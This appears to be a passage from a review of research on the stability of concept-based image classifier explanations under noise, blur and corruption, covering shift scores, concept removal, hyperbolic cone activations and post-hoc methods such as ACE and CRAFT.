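The value d is the average absolute change in a concept's score across all photos, corruptions and severities, using the scores before DCBM's softmax. If noise moves a concept's score from 0.70 to 0.66 in one photo and from 0.60 to 0.66 in another, the changes are 0.04 and 0.06, so d is 0.05. For DCBM's ImageNet concepts, most values of d were near 0.05, but the most fragile concepts reached about 0.12.

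The stable concepts came mostly from large, sharp crops of whole objects, and the fragile ones from small, blurry slivers. CLIP enlarges any crop whose shorter side has fewer than 224 pixels, which applied to about half of DCBM's concepts. To test whether this mattered, the researchers shrank the crops behind some stable concepts until the shorter side had 16 pixels, then recomputed the concepts. The median shift score rose from 0.044 to 0.106. Processing the crops again without shrinking them had no effect. Part of the fragility is therefore an artefact of the method, and builders of such models could reduce it by leaving out tiny crops.

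In a test with only 200 concepts, choosing those with the lowest shift scores gave 4.7 points more accuracy on corrupted photos than choosing at random. Choosing those with the largest crops gave 2.5 points more than random, so crop size explains only part of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the most fragile concepts from each model and trained a new final layer on clean photos. The table gives accuracy on corrupted photos at the middle severity, with the number of concepts that worked best on the training photos.

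| Model and photos | Concepts kept | Accuracy with all concepts | Gain after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | 1.3 points |
| Label-free, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | 1.1 points |
| Post-hoc, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | 0.7 points |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | 9.5 points |
| Label-free, CUB | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | 3.2 points |
| Post-hoc, CUB | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | 1.8 points |

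On clean photos, accuracy fell by at most half a point, except for the post-hoc model on CUB, which lost 1.6 points. Keeping the same number of random concepts always gave worse results than keeping them all, so the gain comes from which concepts were removed. The method also worked on a kind of corruption that the researchers left out when calculating the shift scores, so a user doesn't have to know which kind of noise to expect.

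Removing concepts improves accuracy slightly on ImageNet and by a useful amount on CUB, but the remaining concepts still shift under noise, and their ranking may not be much more stable than before. A concept can also have a low shift score because its score hardly varies between any two photos, which would make it stable but uninformative. Dividing the shift by the concept's usual spread, as the researchers did for the post-hoc model on CUB, corrects for this. Removal can also hide useful details from the reader, since a thin sliver might show the edge of a wing or a beak that distinguishes two species.

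### Concepts as cones

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) changes how the model decides that a concept is present. It uses a version of CLIP that places images and words in hyperbolic space, where the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits concepts that branch like a tree, with general ones such as "animal" near the centre and specific ones such as "dog" further out. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards, and general concepts have wider cones.

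A concept is active if the image lies inside its cone or close enough to it:

activation = max(0, η − angle to the cone's axis / half-width of the cone)

The setting η determines how strict the test is. Suppose η is 1.2 and a cone has a half-width of 40 degrees. An image 30 degrees from the axis has an activation of 1.2 − 30/40 = 0.45. If noise moves the image to 34 degrees, the activation falls to 0.35, but the concept stays active. It becomes inactive only beyond 48 degrees.

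The researchers measured stability by comparing the active concepts for a clean photo with those for its corrupted version. They divided the number of concepts that appear in both sets by the number that appear in at least one. If "beak", "crest" and "feathers" remain active while "sky" replaces "tree", the stability is 3/5, or 0.6.

The test used CIFAR-100-C, which contains small photos in 100 classes with 15 kinds of corruption. At the mildest severity, the hyperbolic model's stability was on average about 0.3 higher than that of a label-free model in ordinary space, whose stability dropped as low as 0.3 for noise. At the harshest severity, the hyperbolic model's stability still averaged above 0.7. The hyperbolic model was also more accurate under 13 of the 15 corruptions.

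The gap is large, and Uyterlinde and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving both models the same average number of active concepts. However, a model that activated the same general concepts for every photo would also be perfectly stable, and wide cones make that easier. They therefore removed roughly the most general fifth of the concepts. Comparing the active concepts of two unrelated photos would show how much of the stability this effect leaves unexplained. Uyterlinde and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully separated the effect of hyperbolic space from that of the activation rule. Their stability figures aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who measured ranks on different photos.

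*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) presents a concept model that works on image segments and loses less accuracy than two other concept models when photos are corrupted by severe noise and blur. The test doesn't measure whether the model's concepts stay the same, so it doesn't show that its explanations are more stable.

### A changed model or an unstable explanation

If noise changes what a model relies on, a faithful explanation has to change as well. A change in the explanation is a fault only if the model still gives the same answer for the same reasons. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) gives the example of a classifier that responds partly to background noise. An explanation of exactly what this classifier does should include the noise, but someone who wants to understand the objects in the photos would prefer an explanation that leaves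 it out.

A photo's content can also change while its correct label stays the same. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes replacing a water background with land. "Water" should then disappear from the explanation, even if the model still predicts the same bird.

Concept bottleneck models change the classifier so that concept scores are part of its calculation. A full list of contributions therefore can't differ from what the model does. For the cockatoo with missing pixels, both the contributions and the answer changed. Motion blur on the same photo changed the order of the contributions just as visibly, but their total still favoured "cockatoo", so the label stayed the same.

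Mild noise often seems to change the explanation without changing the label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues removed one pixel in 64 in a regular pattern. DCBM's accuracy fell only from 95% to 92%, but its top concept changed in 85% of the photos. Since 5% of the photos were misclassified before the noise and 8% after it, at least 72% had a new top concept and the same correct label. Checking that the label is unchanged is therefore not enough to ensure that the explanation is too.

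However, a new top concept doesn't always mean that the grounds have changed much. Suppose "crest" and "white feathers" have standardized scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and both have a weight of 1 for "cockatoo". If noise swaps the two scores, the top concept changes but the total stays at 3.9. Zhang and colleagues also rank concepts by their scores, without the class weights. Only about 1% of the weights in the final layers of the label-free and post-hoc models are nonzero, so the top concept may not affect the prediction. With thousands of concepts, noise may also replace a concept with a near-duplicate. The low rank correlations make it unlikely that close ties explain all the changes at high severity, but counting changes in the top concept probably overstates how often the model's grounds changed substantially.

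Deliberate attacks can change the concepts a model predicts without changing its label. Zhang and colleagues cite *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) for showing this with tiny, specially designed changes to a photo. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks of this kind that remove a concept, add one, or do both. These attacks show that such changes are possible, but not how often ordinary noise causes them.

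### What is known about post-hoc methods

Post-hoc methods could show the other kind of failure, because the explanation is separate from the model. In the wheel-and-sky example, the network never uses the cluster labels, so noise may switch the explanation from "wheel" to "sky" while barely changing the patch's effect on the class score. No published test appears to measure how often this happens with ACE or CRAFT on photos with ordinary noise or blur.

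The closest test is in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), which uses CRP to explain why a network classified a photo as a teapot rather than a vase, or the reverse. The method finds the most similar photo from the other class, treats each of the 512 channels in a late layer as a concept, and lists the relevant channels that only one of the two photos has. Adding Gaussian noise significantly changed the average length of these lists, whether they covered the most or least relevant channels. Turning the photo upside down had little effect, but tilting it by 10 degrees often changed the length.

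The change in the length of the channel lists under noise is weak evidence of instability. The paper reports shorter lists in its results section but longer ones in its discussion, so even the direction of the change is unclear. Length is also a poor measure, because all 17 channels in a list could be replaced by others without changing its length. The researchers didn't check which channels changed.

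In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues ran ICE on attacked images and found that concepts changed rank and new ones appeared. The attacks were designed to change the network's answer, for example from "fire truck" to "taxi", so a correct explanation should change too.

Two other tests of stability used different measures. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) scores how often a concept occurs in a class, according to the network's activations. On handwritten digits, these scores still matched the known answers, such as a loop in every 8, after attacks on the images. But the scores are averages over many images, so errors in individual explanations can cancel out. *MACE* (2020) compares heatmaps before and after noise is added, which shows whether the highlighted area moves but not whether the order of the concepts changes.

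A direct test of ACE or CRAFT would have to check the model and the explanation separately. Researchers could start with photos whose class scores barely change under noise, but the blurred cockatoo shows that a model can give the same answer using different concepts. They would therefore also have to change parts of the clean and noisy photos, for instance by masking the wheel in both, and compare the effects on the class score. If masking the wheel lowers the van score equally in both photos, but only the clean photo's explanation mentions a wheel, the noisy photo's explanation is at fault. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) proposes a related audit, which alters selected regions of an image and records how each concept responds.
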